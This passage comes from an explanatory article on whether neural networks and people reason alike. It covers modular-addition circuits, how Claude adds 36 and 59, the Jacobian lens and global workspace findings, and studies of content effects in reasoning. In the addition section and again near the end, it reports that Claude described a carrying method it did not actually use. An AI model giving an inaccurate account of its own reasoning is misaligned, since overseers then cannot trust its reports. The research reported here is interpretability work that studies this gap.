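The match with gaze is hard to interpret, because in five of the eight patterns the symbol that appears once is also the answer. People may look at it because it is unusual or because they have solved the puzzle. Either way, some of the model's attention heads can focus on the same symbol as people do without the model relying on those heads to answer. Similarly, The Transmitter reports that the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay found units in an image-trained network that responded only to particular objects but were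 unrelated to the network's overall ability to identify things.

Removing 130 repetition heads from Llama-3.1-70B had a larger effect, lowering its accuracy from 70.5 to 65 per cent. A classifier could still identify the pattern perfectly from the activity of later concept-vector heads, so the model still had information identifying the pattern but had lost some of its ability to answer.

These results come from one task and one kind of brain signal. The frontal EEG may reflect where people looked and how difficult they found each pattern, as well as how they reasoned. Averaging across the group hides differences between people, and people with more usable data counted for more. The 28 pairs of patterns are not independent, because each pattern appears in seven of them. A different brain signal might have picked out the heads the models needed most.

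The models had to answer without written reasoning, and their accuracy ranged from 25 to 87.5 per cent. Removing heads can't reveal much about a model that already fails most of the time. A small drop in accuracy can also be misleading when other heads do the same job as the removed ones.

### Evidence that alignment goes with performance

Two other studies link brain alignment more closely to performance. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) adapted the test neuroscientists use to find language areas in the brain and applied it to units in language models. The units it picked out were important to the models' performance and matched brain activity better than random units did. Merlin and Toneva (2026) trained models to predict brain activity poorly, and the models then did worse on other tasks.

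Pinier and colleagues argue that their results need not conflict with these findings. AlKhamissi and colleagues selected units that respond to language, and such units could be both useful and brain-like even if the most brain-like ones are not the most useful. Merlin and Toneva's training changed whole models, so it may have damaged information that many parts of a model share. That damage would lower performance even if the heads most similar to a brain recording contributed little to the answer.

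A closer comparison would use the same task throughout. Researchers could train a model to match the frontal EEG less well on the eight patterns, then check whether it became worse at completing them while keeping its other abilities. They still could not run the equivalent test on people, because nobody can switch off a few selected circuits in a healthy person's frontal cortex.

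## How networks add numbers

A match between brain recordings and a network's activity doesn't show what steps either one takes. Addition makes the steps easier to study, because we can write out several complete methods and check which one a network follows. Researchers have done this most thoroughly with small transformers that do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

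On a 12-hour clock, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12, which means adding the numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 12. The results run from 0 to 11, with 0 in place of 12.

### The Clock and the Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two methods a network could use. Both begin by placing each number on a circle. The number t gets an angle of 30t degrees, which the network represents as the vector (cos 30t°, sin 30t°). For example, nine has an angle of 270 degrees and the vector (0, −1), and five has an angle of 150 degrees and the vector (−0.87, 0.50).

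The Clock method adds the angles. The total is 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, and 60 degrees is the position of 2. Since the network has only coordinates to work with, it needs the standard formulas for the sum of two angles:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 9 and 5, these give 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.50 = 0.50 and (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.50 = 0.87. The vector (0.50, 0.87) points to 2.

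The Pizza method averages the two vectors, which gives (−0.43, −0.25). This point lies inside the circle, at an angle of 210 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 420 degrees, so the answer is again 2.

A network can approximately double the angle using absolute values. If the average vector is (x, y), it calculates |x| − |y| and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2. For 9 and 5, this gives the vector (0.18, 0.35), which points to about 63 degrees, and the nearest number is still 2. Zhong and colleagues found more complicated versions of this calculation in real networks.

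The weakness of the Pizza method is that the average vector gets shorter as the two numbers get further apart on the circle, and is zero when they are opposite each other. The average for 1 and 7 is (0, 0), and so is the average for 2 and 8, although the answers should be 8 and 10. A network that used the Pizza method on a single circle could not distinguish these sums, whereas one that used the Clock method could.

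### How researchers found the Clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training. The network soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

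The network gave the same answers to the training sums before and after the change, but at first it had memorised them and later it calculated them. To find out how, Nanda and colleagues looked for repeating patterns in its weights and activity. They found that it placed the numbers on several circles and relied mainly on five. Consecutive numbers on these five are 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 steps apart, depending on the circle, and each step is 1/113 of a turn.

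Using several circles makes the right answer stand out. On each circle, the network scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. If there were only one circle, with neighbouring numbers one step apart, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. If the scores from all five circles are added with equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

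Nanda and colleagues tested their account by changing the network. Removing the five key frequencies, which correspond to the five circles, reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95 per cent of frequencies improved it slightly. A formula based on the five circles also explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores for possible answers. These results are strong evidence that the network used the circles, but weaker evidence about how it combined two points on a circle, because removing the circles would ruin the Pizza method as well.

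### Small changes that select the method

Zhong and colleagues suspected that the method a network learns depends on which operations it can easily perform. The Clock formulas multiply a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. Attention can do this because it multiplies values by weights that depend on the input. The Pizza method needs only absolute values, which a feed-forward layer can produce.

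"The Clock and the Pizza" compares two kinds of one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 59. One kind had ordinary attention, while the other gave every position the same fixed weight. In the fixed-attention network, the score for the right answer fell as the two numbers got further apart, as the Pizza method predicts. When the researchers isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in this network's scores, and the Clock formula explained 75 per cent. In the network with ordinary attention, the score depended much less on distance.

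The fixed-attention network got 33 per cent of sums right with one circle and 91 per cent with three. The Pizza method works poorly for numbers that are opposite each other on a circle, but extra circles make up for this because the same numbers can be close together on another circle.

Zhong and colleagues then mixed the two kinds of attention in different proportions. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks needed a larger share before they switched. All the networks in this comparison got every test sum right, so nobody could have detected the switch from accuracy.

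Many networks used neither method in its pure form, and some seemed to combine the two. By a strict test, only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers placed the numbers on circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work to analyse in detail.

### A single algorithm behind both

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one algorithm, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders.

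The theorem gives another way to add 9 and 5 on the dial. Divided by 3, the numbers leave remainders of 0 and 2, so the answer must leave a remainder of 2. That narrows it to 2, 5, 8 or 11. Divided by 4, both numbers leave a remainder of 1, so the answer must leave a remainder of 2. That narrows it to 2, 6 or 10. The answer is 2, the only number on both lists.

This doesn't work exactly for 113, which is prime, but circles can approximate it. On the circle where each number is 14 steps beyond the last, 8 is 112 steps beyond 0, one short of a full turn, so 0 and 8 are almost at the same point. On the circle with jumps of 35 steps, they are nearly opposite. One circle can therefore narrow the answer to a group such as 0, 8 and 16, and the other circles can pick out the right member. This description applies whether the network multiplies coordinates or averages vectors.

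The theory predicts that the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in transformers with both kinds of attention and in networks without attention. When the modulus was 66, which has several factors, the networks tended to use circles that divide the numbers into exact remainder groups. These results are better evidence for the theory than finding neurons that fit its general definition, because, as McCracken and colleagues acknowledge, any neuron whose response follows a wave would fit it.

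In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, a later paper with many of the same authors, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that even the networks with ordinary attention don't use the Clock method as Zhong and colleagues described it. The input to the feed-forward layer's neurons formed a filled disc, which is what averaging produces. Under the Clock method, attention would already have produced points on a circle of sums before that layer. One of Zhong and colleagues' own Clock networks showed the same disc, and its neurons responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, a pattern Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of the Pizza method.

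Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues repeated the comparison with hundreds of trained networks and found the two kinds nearly identical at this stage, which is good evidence that they start in the same way. However, Zhong and colleagues had found that the final scores depended on distance much more in one network than in the other. The networks may therefore share an early step but finish differently.

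Networks with quite different designs can also use similar methods. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examined a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. The model took pictures that stood for numbers and produced a picture that stood for their sum. It too turned its inputs into repeating waves and combined them using the formulas for adding angles.

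### How finely to describe an algorithm

Whether two networks add "in the same way" depends on how detailed the description is. Suppose one network has memorised the answer to every possible sum, another uses the Clock method and a third uses the Pizza method.

| Description of the method | Networks that fit it |
|---|---|
| Gives the right answer to every sum | All three |
| Combines evidence from several circles | Clock and Pizza |
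| Multiplies a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other | Clock only |

All three descriptions are true, but they are useful for different purposes. The middle one is enough to tell whether a network will handle new sums, while predicting trouble with opposite numbers requires the last. Any two networks will differ if described in enough detail, as will the pencil movements of any two people adding on paper.

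The names of the levels can be unclear. McCracken and colleagues call their discovery an abstract algorithm but place it at Marr's computational level, which concerns what a system computes, not how it does so. Pylyshyn's strong equivalence also requires two systems to use the same basic operations. If multiplication and absolute value count as basic, the Clock and the Pizza are not strongly equivalent, even though they share a general plan.

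This flexibility makes it easy to reach the verdict one wants. A critic could describe a model in great detail and people only in outline, and conclude that the two reason differently. A fair comparison must describe both at the same level of detail and allow for differences among people.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a network trained to multiply modulo a prime number does so by adding. Researchers had thought such networks used a different and messier algorithm because they analysed them with a method suited to addition, which showed waves of every frequency. With a method suited to multiplication, a few frequencies stand out.

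For example, the first six powers of 3 modulo 7 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 4 is the fourth power and 5 is the fifth, we can multiply them by adding their exponents, which gives the ninth power. The powers repeat every six places, so the ninth is the same as the third, which is 6. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, since 4 × 5 = 20 and 20 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

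Language models learn arithmetic from text, along with everything else. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, adds 36 and 59 in a single forward pass. They found two paths that run in parallel:

- **The size of the answer.** Some features respond to adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. They activate others that stand for a sum near 92.
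- **The last digit.** Other features respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. They activate features for a sum that ends in 5.

The model combines the two to get 95. The estimate of 92 doesn't have to be exact, because numbers that end in 5 are ten apart and 95 is the closest. In a sense, both paths narrow down the answer, much as the circles do in the small networks.

The features for the last digit also work outside plain sums. In a list of scientific references, the model had to predict the year in which volume 36 of a journal appeared. It added 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, and got 1995. When the researchers replaced the features for 6 + 9 with those for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses these features to add and hasn't just memorised 36 + 59 = 95.

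The evidence for the whole account is less complete. Lindsey and colleagues traced the paths by building a more interpretable copy of the model, which reproduces the original imperfectly. They say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same two paths, but no sign of the carrying Claude described. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model may have learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of adding. Claude's explanation, like those of the shoppers who chose stockings, came after the answer and played no part in producing it.

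### Adding at school and in the head

Children learn to add from right to left. To add 36 and 59, a child adds 6 and 9, writes 5, carries 1, and then adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9 tens. The 1 is carried because the right-hand column came to more than nine. Claude's estimate serves the same purpose as the carry by ruling out 85, the answer a child would get by forgetting the 1.

Lindsey and colleagues note that Claude, like many people, has memorised the sums of one-digit numbers. People also have more than one way to add. Someone adding 36 and 59 in her head might add 60 and take away 1. If a multiple-choice test offered 85, 94, 95 and 105, she might notice that the answer must end in 5 and be a little under 100. That is close to Claude's method, although most people would not use it to produce an answer without options to choose from.

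Experiments suggest that exact and approximate addition are partly separate in people too. In 1999, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues taught bilingual volunteers to solve new sums in one of their languages. The volunteers were then slower to give exact answers in their other language, but estimated equally well in both. This resembles the division in Claude only loosely, because the experiment doesn't show that people combine an estimate with a last digit.

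Claude's method of addition differs from the one taught in schools, but comparing it only with that method would exaggerate the difference between Claude and people.

### A bag of heuristics or a spiral

Other researchers doubt that language models use anything as orderly as an algorithm. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models with 6 billion to 70 billion parameters do simple arithmetic. They copied activity between runs to find the parts that mattered, then examined individual neurons. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of the middle and later layers were enough to keep the answers correct.

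Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. For example, one becomes active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and makes answers in that range more likely. It helps a little with 226 − 68, which is 158. Other neurons respond when a number in the question falls within a certain range. No single neuron determines the answer, but their combined effect usually favours the right answer.

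Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and contrast it with both memorisation and a general algorithm. They matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule, although they counted any overlap above 60 per cent of the relevant sums as a match. They also found that the rules accounted for most of the model's arithmetic from early in training. Nanda and colleagues' small network, by contrast, first memorised answers and then replaced them with a general method.

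In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reached a different conclusion about some of the same models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They found that these models represent numbers on something like a spiral, which combines a straight line for a number's size with circles on which numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. They argued that the models add by a version of the Clock method, and supported this by intervening on the models' activity.

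These accounts are more alike than they sound. A neuron that is most active for answers between 150 and 180 responds to a stretch of the line, and one that is most active for answers ending in 5 responds to a position on the circle that repeats every 10 steps. Researchers may see a set of separate rules when they study one neuron at a time, and a spiral when they study many together. Claude's two paths also fit this description, since one tracks size and the other tracks the last digit.

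Researchers still disagree about how well the parts fit together. A model that accurately rotates points on a spiral should do about equally well on all sums of a similar size, whereas the mistakes of a model that relies on a loose collection of rules should cluster where few rules apply or where the rules conflict. All these models date from 2024 or earlier and had to answer without writing out any steps, so the results may not apply to newer models or to written calculations.

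### When several explanations fit one network

The dispute about the spiral is an example of a general problem, which is that more than one explanation of a network may pass the same tests. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence can single out one value for it. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests.

Maxime Méloux and colleagues investigated this in 2025 using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. The networks computed simple logical functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is true. Several subsets of a network's parts, called circuits, could each reproduce the whole network's behaviour. A single circuit could also have several interpretations, and more than one algorithm could match the same network.

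The same logical function can be computed in different ways. "Exactly one of two statements is true" is equivalent to both "at least one is true, but not both" and "the first is true and the second isn't, or the other way round". If a network has redundant components, researchers may also be able to remove either of two components without changing the answer, and so find two circuits that both seem complete.

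Researchers often use a standard called causal abstraction to judge whether a network follows an algorithm. An algorithm meets this standard if its variables can be matched to parts of the network's activity, so that changing a part affects the network's output in the same way that changing the matching variable affects the algorithm's. In school addition, one such variable is the carried digit. To test whether a network uses it, researchers could run the network on 36 + 59, where the carry is 1, and on 11 + 12, where it is 0. They would then copy the activity thought to hold the carry from the second run into the first. If the network carries digits, its answer should change from 95 to 85.

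The method that Lindsey and colleagues describe predicts a different result. If researchers copied the size estimate from 11 + 12 into 36 + 59, the network should answer 25, the number near 23 that ends in 5. A carry can only change the answer by ten, so the experiment could distinguish the two methods.

The weak point of this test is how researchers match the algorithm's variables to the network's activity. In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that if the matching can use any mathematical function, however complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions every network matches every algorithm. This is because a complicated function can do the algorithm's computation itself. Suppose a network stores only the numbers 36 and 59, and no carry. A flexible enough function could calculate the carry from them. To change the carry to 0, it could replace the network's activity with another state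 that produces 85, so the network would pass the test without ever having computed a carry.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They took an algorithm for working out who receives something in a sentence and matched it perfectly to language models with random weights, which could not do that task at all.

Claims about a network's algorithm are therefore testable only if researchers limit how they match it to the network. Several restrictions help:

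- **Simple matching.** Most researchers allow only linear functions, which add up activity with fixed weights. A linear function has little room to do the calculation itself.
- **Predictions made in advance.** Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before they measured the effects of changing them.
- **New examples.** The match should hold for sums that the researchers did not use to find it.
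- **A random network as a control.** If the same procedure also finds the algorithm in a network that can't add, the match means nothing.
- **Rival algorithms.** The experiment should include changes for which the rivals predict different answers, such as 85 and 25.

A test that requires a linear match could miss a carry that the network stores in a form no linear function can read. A failed test would therefore show only that the network has no linearly readable carry.

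## Tracing inference inside language models

Unlike addition, most reasoning has no textbook methods that researchers can look for inside a network, but some questions have an obvious middle step. A person asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas will probably think of Texas and then of Austin. A language model might do the same, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence. If researchers can find the activity in the model that stands for Texas, they can change it and see whether the answer changes.

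### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" in a single forward pass. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated others that push the model towards naming a capital. Together, the Texas and capital-naming features favoured "Austin". The researchers also found a shortcut that ran alongside this two-step route.

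They then suppressed or replaced groups of features in the original model:

| Change to Claude's activity | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | Claude named other states' capitals |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | Claude gave a completion that was not a capital |
| Replace the Texas features with California features | Claude answered "Sacramento" |

The California features came from a matching prompt about Oakland. The answer "Sacramento" is the most informative result because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced it. Claude must therefore have a step that finds a state's capital. The experiment doesn't show how much the normal answer depends on that step, since the memorised link may also contribute.

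Claude can also prepare a word well before writing it. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. Suppressing these features and adding one for "green" changed the probabilities for the last word of the couplet, but only when the researchers did this at the line break.

These examples show what can happen inside Claude but don't establish what usually happens. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half of the poems they examined, and got satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose to publish successful cases, and say that even these capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

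Some of the gaps come from the method. The interpretable copy of the model is imperfect even with 30 million features. It also uses the original's attention patterns, so the tracing can't explain why Claude attended to "Dallas". On the prompts that couldn't be traced, Claude may take similar steps in a form the method can't detect, or do something much less orderly.

### Words a model is ready to say

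*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026), a paper from Anthropic, studies such middle steps more systematically in newer Claude models. It introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens, which picks out activity that makes a model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later in the text.

For a given layer, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in the activity at one position would change the network's final vector at that position and at later ones. They average these effects over many positions and a thousand prompts to get a matrix, J. To read a layer's activity h, they calculate

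word probabilities = softmax(W × norm(J × h)),

where norm rescales the vector, W converts it into a score for every word or piece of a word in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The averaging is important because the effects in a single prompt would mix a general readiness to say "spider" with whatever that prompt happens to do with the idea.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens detected it in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" in the model's activity, its answer changed from 8 to 6. For example, if the directions for the two words were at right angles and the activity measured 0.9 along the spider direction and 0.1 along the ant direction, the swap would change these numbers to 0.1 and 0.9 and leave the rest of the activity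 alone.

Gurnee and colleagues made similar swaps in other tasks:

| Task | Swap | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a line to rhyme with "The soldier marched into the night" | "fight" for "light" | "…the coming fight" | "…morning light" |
| Give the opposite of "small", in Chinese | English "big" for "long" | Chinese for "big" | Chinese for "long" |
| Name a famous author in the language of a Spanish passage | "Spanish" for "French" | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |

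In the couplet, the swap changed "coming" to "morning" before the model reached the rhyme, so the planned word was affecting the words before it.

On 50 two-step factual questions, the swap produced the intended new answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70 per cent of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates make it much harder to dismiss the spider result as luck.

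Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether swapping the animals changes the answer only because the spider direction contains a trace of the number 8. If so, swaps of the middle step should take effect at the same depth as swaps of the answer itself. They took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network.

They also tested whether the activity that the lens finds matters more than other activity about the same concept. To represent each concept without relying on the lens, they averaged the model's activity over varied prompts that implied it. They then split each average into a part made from up to 25 word directions and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of 90 questions, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. When the researchers also stopped the concept from re-entering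 the word directions in later layers, swapping the remainder worked in only 6 per cent.

Opus 4.5 used successive layers for the successive steps of a longer calculation. When it worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42, and finally 49 in the last layers.

### The comparison with a global workspace

Global workspace theory holds that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, outside awareness. On this account, information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace with limited room, where many other processes can use it. People can then describe the information, hold it in mind and reason with it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts the circuits that adjust a reader's posture with a deliberate plan about where to go shopping.

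Gurnee and colleagues argue that activity built from a small number of directions, each tied to a word, does a similar job in Claude. They call this activity the J-space, and their best evidence is that only some tasks depend on it. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. It used information about the language in both tasks, but only naming it depended on the part they had changed.

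Counting letters gave a similar result. To continue a passage with lines of a fixed width, a model has to track the length of each line. No numbers appeared in the J-space while Claude did this. When the researchers asked Claude how long a line was, numbers did appear, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65.

A workspace should also make one piece of information available for many purposes. To test this, the researchers made the same swap, such as France for China, in questions about a country's capital, language and continent. They also tested months, animals and numbers. The intended answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swap worked well for countries and poorly for numbers. This is mixed evidence for broad availability, although the model may store small numbers in a form that the lens misses.

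Next, the researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at each position, across a range of layers. When they used the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify a sentence's sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about facts. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps. This fits the idea that writing out steps replaces some of the work the model would otherwise have to do internally.

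The evidence for deliberate control is weaker. When told to think about citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, the model had "orange" in its J-space. When told to ignore a concept, it represented that concept less often than when told to concentrate on it, but more often than when the concept wasn't mentioned. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to people told not to think of a white bear. They also found that merely mentioning a concept could make the model represent it almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it, so some of the apparent control may just be a response to the word.

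Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that Claude has the whole structure that global workspace theory attributes to brains. In that theory, separate specialised processors compete for entry to a workspace, and recurrent connections broadcast its contents back to them. The researchers did not identify separate processors in Claude, and a forward pass has no recurrent connections.

### Outside assessments

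Anthropic invited several outside researchers to comment before publication, and their replies appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark but also list differences from the human case. For example, the J-space holds about 25 active word directions, whereas people can usually keep three or four things in working memory. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because several words can describe one idea, and later analyses suggested about six coherent ideas in total.

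Dehaene and Naccache also wanted evidence of ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing response that occurs when information enters the human workspace. Gurnee and colleagues mixed the input vectors for two countries in different proportions. In early layers, the model's activity changed gradually with the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it settled on one country or the other. This resembles ignition, but it doesn't show that different contents compete for limited room.

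Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, accept that Claude has some representations that it can report and reason with, but they are less sure that these form one system. Claude might use one mechanism for the middle steps of arithmetic and another for planning a poem, with little connection between the two. The lens could detect both because it detects any activity that makes later words more likely. For the same reason, it isn't very surprising that this activity has wide effects on the model.

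The most direct check came from Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how language models work internally. He and two colleagues built a Jacobian lens for an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda says they replicated the core claims, and he is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate steps. But they could not replicate the poetry and arithmetic tests, and he thinks this could be because his team made mistakes or because the model was weaker.

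His result for two-step questions is relevant to the spider example. In Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the middle step. Nanda suggests the questions were too easy and involved pairs such as France and Paris. A model might represent Paris as roughly "French" plus "capital city" and could combine these two ideas at once, without first identifying the country and then looking up its capital. Swapping France for another country would still change the answer. The difference in depth that Gurnee and colleagues measured counts against this explanation for Claude, but nobody has yet shown the same difference in Qwen.

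Nanda takes no strong position on whether the working memory is like a global workspace, and warns that it is easy to read too much into such comparisons after the fact. *J-Space*, an explainer on the website Hugging Face, addresses the separate question of subjective experience and concludes that the findings do not show whether Claude has it.

### An organisation that nobody designed

Claude's architecture doesn't separate a workspace, or shared store, from specialised processes, and its training didn't explicitly reward such a separation. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that a workspace may be a universal solution for systems that have to chain steps of reasoning, reuse the results and report on them.

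If they are right, the differences between transformers and brains matter less than they seem to. The brain's workspace depends on activity that circulates through recurrent connections. A transformer's forward pass has no such connections, but the swaps suggest that its layers can do at least part of the same job. This gives some reason to think it more likely that a model and a person organise their reasoning in similar ways.

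It is a modest reason, because Claude did not develop independently of people. Human writing consists of ideas that people could put into words, often with the steps connecting them. A network that learns to predict such writing may develop activity that stands for ideas it could put into words, whether or not every flexible reasoner needs it. A better test would be to train a network on something other than human language, such as moves in an unfamiliar game, and look for the same division between flexible and routine processing.

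Two systems can also share an organisation that makes results available to all their parts, yet calculate those results differently. Claude, for instance, said it had added 36 and 59 by the school method, but it had used a different one. Dehaene and Naccache cite this mismatch as a sign that a model, like a person, can report some of its thinking accurately and invent the rest.

### Roles instead of words

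Other research has looked for the reusable symbols that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought reasoning required. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yukang Yang and colleagues studied how models continue simple patterns. Given "cat, tree, cat" and then "lamp, road", a model should answer "lamp", because the third word repeats the first. The researchers describe three stages, each with its own attention heads:

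1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads replace the words with roles, so that "cat, tree, cat" becomes A, B, A.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the pattern of roles to predict that the next role is A.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads find the word that currently fills role A, which is "lamp".

Yang and colleagues tested this account by copying the heads' activity between prompts and by disabling heads. If the account is right, the middle stage works the same way whatever the words are. This resembles the role-and-filler structure that would make a network systematic, and it too arose through training. But in this task, nothing about lamps or roads helps to predict the answer. Everyday problems are full of content that does help, and a model that can reason with abstract roles may not do so when the content suggests an answer.

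### Stew on the table

Content influences people even when they know a rule that makes it irrelevant. Adults can explain that a number is even if its last digit is even, yet they often mistake 798 for an odd number. Many of those who classify it correctly still call it "less even" than 400. Studdiford and Lupyan cite this result from Lupyan's earlier research, along with older studies in which people applied an "if… then" rule correctly in one setting and wrongly in another.

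Studdiford and Lupyan's own experiment, which included the questions about what is north of Ali, used 433 two-choice problems in 11 categories. The 142 participants had to choose the outcome of an event in some problems and its cause in others, and they averaged 71 per cent correct. Studdiford and Lupyan gave the same problems to 46 language models. Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small open model, best matched people's pattern of difficulty and averaged 61 per cent correct.

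The table shows eight of the categories. The model's margin is its score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one, so a negative number means it tended to score the wrong answer higher.

| What the problem is about | People correct | Gemma's margin |
|---|---|---|
| An action that changes an object's state | 92% | 15.7 |
| An action that moves an object | 88% | 12.0 |
| An action that leaves an object's state unchanged | 79% | 2.7 |
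| Whether a distant place is in front or behind | 75% | 4.5 |
| An action that leaves an object where it was | 70% | −1.0 |
| Whether a nearby object is in front or behind | 67% | 1.3 |
| Whether a distant place is north or south | 64% | −2.5 |
| Whether a nearby object is north or south | 58% | −7.3 |

People's accuracy and Gemma's margin correlated at 0.89 across all 11 categories, counting questions about causes and outcomes separately. Stronger models were less like people. DeepSeek-R1 got 90 per cent right and GPT-5.2 87 per cent, partly by avoiding mistakes that people often made. So, at least on these problems, a close match with people is not a sign of better reasoning.

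Some errors depended on a single word. Asked whether coffee on the table gets warmer or colder when Ali turns on the stove, people correctly said colder in 79 per cent of cases. When "stew" replaced "coffee", fewer than 1 per cent did. People also did well when the problem was reversed. Told that Ali turned on the stove and the soup got colder, they could work out that the soup must have been on the table. So they had the relevant knowledge but often didn't use it when asked what would happen next.

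The models matched people less closely when only such details changed. In another set of problems designed to isolate these details, Gemma's margins correlated with people's accuracy at 0.40, which accounts for about 16 per cent of the variation. The figure of 0.89 comes from averages over whole categories, and much of it may reflect which kinds of problem are hard for almost any solver. Simple measures of word frequency or predictability did not explain the match.

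Crowd workers sometimes use chatbots to answer surveys, so the participants' answers might have resembled the models' only because some came from chatbots. Studdiford and Lupyan checked whether the participants fell into two groups, one much closer to the models than the other, and found no evidence that they did.

### Which attention heads make a model human-like

To find out why Gemma resembled people, Studdiford and Lupyan compared two kinds of change to each problem. Changing "The painting is north of Ali" to "The painting is south of Ali" changes the relation and therefore the right answer. Changing "painting" to "mountain" changes only the content. For each attention head, they estimated how much patching in its activity from the altered problem would shift the model's preference between the two answers. They classed heads as content-sensitive if they responded more to changes of content,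 and as abstract if they responded more to changes of relation.

The activity of both kinds of head helped to predict which problems people would get right, but the content-sensitive heads were better predictors. Their advantage was small after the researchers controlled for problem type and word predictability, amounting to at most about 5 per cent of the variation in people's accuracy.

Disabling the most content-sensitive heads quickly reduced the match between Gemma and people, while disabling the most abstract heads reduced it less than disabling heads at random. Studdiford and Lupyan found the same pattern across the 15 models they analysed this way. Gemma represents abstract relations, but its resemblance to people seems to depend much more on heads that respond to content.

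A simpler explanation, general damage to the model, could account for part of this result. Content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, where damage can affect everything that follows. A model that can no longer distinguish paintings from mountains may not be able to process the problem properly. Disabling these heads also reduced the model's accuracy more than disabling the others, which is consistent with this explanation. The random heads are only a partial control because they came from throughout the network. A fairer comparison would disable random heads from the same layers and check whether the model still resembled people less when its accuracy had fallen by the same amount.

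### From models back to people

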